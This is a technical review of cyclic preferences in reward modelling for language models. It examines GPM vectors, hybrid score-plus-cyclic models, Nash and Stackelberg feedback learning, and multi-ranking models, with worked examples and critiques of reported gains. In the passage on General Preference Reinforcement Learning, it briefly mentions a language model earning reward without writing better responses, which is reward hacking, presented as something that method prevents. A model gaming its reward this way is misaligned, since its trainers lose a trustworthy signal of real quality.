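### How likely a majority cycle is

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if three or more raters draw their rankings at random, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Since no set of scores can agree with every majority in a cycle, they conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

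That conclusion depends on how the raters draw their rankings. In the simpler version of the theorem, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, each response has a weight w, and a rater fills in a ranking from the top, picking each remaining response with probability proportional to its weight. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with log w as the score, so a reward model would fit the whole population perfectly. The cycles arise because three raters are a small sample, and with many responses some of their majorities will differ from the population's. The theorem is a good reason not to infer much from cycles in small panels, but it isn't evidence that a population's preferences are cyclic.

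For three responses, Liu, Long and colleagues also looked at every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings. About 6% of the divisions produce a cycle.

### Vectors in place of scores

The General Preference Model (GPM), which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced in 2024, gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, x and y, and

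log odds of preferring A to B = x(A) · y(B) − y(A) · x(B).

This product is antisymmetric, which means swapping A and B flips its sign, as a preference requires. If the vectors have length 1, the product equals the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. So A beats B whenever B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A.

If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240°, then B is 120° anticlockwise from A, C is 120° anticlockwise from B, and A is 120° anticlockwise from C. The sine of 120° is about 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time.

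Scores are a special case, because the formula reduces to x(A) − x(B) when y is 1 for every response. Longer vectors add more planes like this one, and the model sums their contributions with weights that depend on the prompt. Vectors of 2n numbers can reproduce any table of log odds among n responses, although the experiments used only two to eight numbers. The method also takes less computation than a model that reads two responses together, which has to process 45 pairs to compare ten responses, whereas this method needs only ten vectors.

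The paper tested the GPM on the cycles it had built from UltraFeedback's ratings. The GPM predicted every test comparison correctly, while score models got between 50% and 63% right. No score model can get more than two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right. But the paper made these cycles by switching criteria between pairs, so three ordinary score models could have fitted all of them if the labels had recorded the criterion. The paper also gives several examples of cycles that it argues occur without a change of criteria, but these are too few to show how common such cycles are.

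### A score plus a cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the GPM has trouble representing a response that beats all the others. If A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three, two numbers per vector cannot represent these preferences. D can beat the others only if they all lie within half a turn anticlockwise of it, but three vectors that form a cycle have to surround the origin. Four numbers are enough, because one plane can hold the cycle while the other puts D ahead.

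Huang and colleagues go further and claim that no fixed vector length can guarantee, for every cycle, a vector for D that beats all the items in it. Their proof only shows that no such vector exists when the cycle's vectors are fixed in a particular arrangement, with the same pattern in every plane. A model can arrange the cycle differently, and the paper's own construction with four numbers works for a cycle of any length. A good arrangement also exists for longer vectors, but whether training finds one is an open question.

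Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model avoids the problem by using the split into a score part and a cyclic part:

log odds of preferring A to B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part of A and B,

where r is an ordinary score and a GPM supplies the cyclic part. The cyclic part is bounded, so a high enough score puts D above any cycle.

They tested this on UltraFeedback prompts with four responses. Three responses formed a cycle, again created by switching criteria, and the fourth beat them on every criterion used. Models first learned to recognise the best response, raising their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage faster than a GPM with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with two numbers never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry. The best possible score model would have got five of the six comparisons right, or 83%.

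They also trained each kind of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows average accuracy over the benchmark's six categories.

| Preference model | Based on Gemma 2B | Based on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, two numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, four numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
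| Hybrid, score plus two numbers | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, score plus four numbers | 57.12% | 70.67% |

### Where the gains come from

RewardBench 2 cannot measure whether a model represents cycles. Its items test whether the model ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, and a good enough set of scores would do that perfectly. The same is true of the original RewardBench, which compares two responses per prompt. On that benchmark, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that the GPM raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% for Gemma 2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These gains therefore did not come from predicting cycles in the test.

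Huang and colleagues cite the hybrid's results in the Ties category, where a question has several correct answers. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% and the score model scored 73.53%. These percentages fit a set of 102 items, so the difference is one item. Differences of a point in the overall average are also hard to interpret without repeated training runs. When Huang and colleagues removed the hybrid's design features one at a time, the change in the average ranged from −1.1 to +0.6 points, and the average rose in three of the 12 tests.

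Extra capacity is a plausible explanation for whatever gain is real. The cyclic part would be purely cyclic if the vectors averaged to zero, but in one trained Gemma model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Write P(A, B) for the antisymmetric product and m for the average vector. Then

P(A, B) = P(A − m, B − m) + P(A, m) − P(B, m).

The last two terms are a difference between two scores, so the "cyclic" part contains a second score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may capture some transitive signal.

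Their experiments on training language models support the same conclusion. In round t of three training rounds, the score part had weight 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part had weight 1 − λ/√t. With their preferred setting, λ = 1, the cyclic part had weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, was 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for equal weights and 38.7% for λ = −1, which favours the cyclic part. With λ = 2, the cyclic part's weight was negative in all three rounds, so training pushed against it, but the win rate was still 40.2%. With λ = −2, which reverses the score part instead, it was 37.3%. The two parts seem to carry much of the same information about general quality.

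The GPM's own training results have a different weakness. In 12 comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, language models trained with the GPM always had a higher raw win rate than those trained with scores. But their answers were longer, and in ten of the 12 their win rate was lower after the correction for length.

A control model that cannot represent cycles would help separate the explanations. It could give each response several scores and add them up with weights that depend on the prompt. It could have about as many parameters as the hybrid, but each response would still get a single total score for a given prompt, which rules out cycles. If it did as well as the hybrid, the hybrid's gain would come from capacity. The ablations in the two papers do not include such a model.

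A rough calculation shows how much accuracy a model could gain by representing natural cycles. In the web-search experiment, the workers' majority votes formed a cycle in 3.7% of triples. If every prompt had three responses and cycles were equally common, even the best score model would get one comparison wrong in each cyclic triple, or about 1.2% of all comparisons. At the 15.3% cycle rate that Jahan and colleagues found for Gemini-2.5 as a judge, it would get 5.1% wrong. These are upper limits on the gain, because some of the cycles are random errors that no model should learn.

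### Training when no response is best

Ordinary training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response to aim for, so training needs another target. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines one using a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and the one whose response a preference model prefers wins. The target is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can win more often by changing only its own policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a "von Neumann winner", since no other policy's responses beat it more than half the time.

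When the preferences work like rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium is a mixture of responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A model that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C, and a model that always answers B or always answers C can be beaten in the same way. If the model instead picks each response a third of the time, then against an opponent that always answers A, its win rate is 50% when it picks A, 30% when it picks B and 70% when it picks C, which averages to 50%. The same holds against B and C, so no opponent can win more than half the time.

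The mixture is less intuitive when the groups differ in size. Suppose 45% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 80%, and C beats A with 55%. In a three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 60%, B gets 10% and C gets 30%. C is three times as likely as B, even though 35% of raters rank B first and only 20% rank C first.

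Liu, Long and colleagues present such mixtures as a way to preserve minority preferences. In this example the mixture includes more than one response, but not in proportion to their support. They also prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats every other by a majority, even if the rest form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The equilibrium always gives the fourth response, although nearly half of the raters preferred the other response in each comparison.

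Reaching a mixture is harder than reaching a single best response. If each round of training moves towards whatever beats the previous model, the model goes from A to C to B and back to A. Nash-MD, from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trains the model against a blend of its current self and a fixed reference model, and penalises both players for moving away from the reference. When the responses are few enough to list, the paper proves that the model converges to the equilibrium of this penalised game. The convergence proofs in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and in Huang and colleagues' paper cover only the average of all the models produced during training, but developers usually keep the last one.

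Another option is to keep the GPM but drop the game. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the GPM's planes as separate training signals and adjusts their weights in response to drift, to stop the language model from earning reward without writing better responses.

### Moving second

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) have the players take turns. A leader writes a response, then a follower sees it and tries to write one that people will prefer. The method is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that move one after the other.

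When three responses form a cycle, the follower can always beat the leader's choice, answering A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader expects this and chooses the response that loses by the least. In the example with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, A gets 45% of the vote against its strongest rival, B gets 35% and C gets 20%, so the leader always chooses A and neither player needs to randomise.

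This arrangement also helps a user who can ask for another answer. Suppose the three groups are equally large and the leader picks at random. Independent draws from the Nash mixture include the user's favourite 56% of the time after two draws and 70% after three. With a leader and a follower, the second response always differs from the first, so the chance is 67% after two responses. It is 100% after three, because the responses then cover the whole cycle.

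Pásztor and colleagues trained five models to score responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The probability of preferring one response to another was the share of the five scores on which the first did at least as well as the second. With 20 responses per prompt, 57% of prompts had at least one majority cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of people, and it can occur even when the same criteria are applied to every pair. But 20 responses contain 1,140 triples, so even a very low rate of cycles per triple could produce the 57%. Three of the five scoring models agreed with the human ratings only 59% to 61% of the time, so some of the cycles may reflect the models' errors.

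The leader did about as well as a model trained with Nash-MD. The follower's responses won 59% of the time against the Nash model's and 60.5% of the time against the leader's. A second attempt alone doesn't explain these wins, since the Nash model's revisions of its own answers won only 49% of the time. The experiment shows that training a model to improve a draft works, but such training would be useful even if every preference fitted a ranking.

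### The case for a plain score

With equally many votes on each pair, the three targets give different answers for the same raters.

| Response | First choice of | Average share of the vote | Nash equilibrium | Stackelberg leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 55% | 60% | Always |
| B | 35% | 57.5% | 10% | Never |
| C | 20% | 37.5% | 30% | Never |

Bradley–Terry scores rank B first because it wins the most votes overall, even though a majority prefers A to B. The rationale is that B does best against a rival picked at random, whereas the Nash and Stackelberg targets are optimized against the rival most likely to win. A user who reads one answer isn't comparing it with the answer most likely to beat it. Koriyama and Liang (2026) make a similar point in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, where they call the Nash objective more pessimistic than reward-based training.

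They also show that the choice matters little when preferences are close to a set of scores. They measure the distance by the largest error that remains after the best fit. When this error is small, the first round of a natural algorithm for Nash training nearly matches ordinary training on a score. A response's score here is its average preference over the reference model's responses. The second round adds a correction for the non-transitive part, and later rounds change only smaller terms. The small cyclic share in the Chatbot Arena votes suggests that a score would often be close enough, though a few responses can still form a strong cycle when the overall share is small.

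A score model does not necessarily do badly on a perfectly even cycle. It gives all three responses the same score, so training that penalises departures from a reference model leaves them in the reference model's proportions. If those proportions were equal, the result is exactly the Nash mixture.

Developers who want to preserve disagreement can also keep scores but use several sets of them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried this on the choices of seven open-weight language models. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should sacrifice. If a model had one ranking plus independent noise, and it usually preferred A to B and B to C, it would prefer A to C at least as often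 as it made either of those choices. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than sampling error could explain. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then assumed that each answer comes from one of several Bradley–Terry models, chosen at random. This often predicted new choices better than a single set of scores. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9, and one ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations. They suggest that language models absorb incompatible values from the many people who wrote and rated their training data. That may explain the results for jokes and moral dilemmas, but almost five rankings were needed to describe how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities, which have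 only one correct order. Those extra rankings are more likely to reflect different errors than incompatible values.
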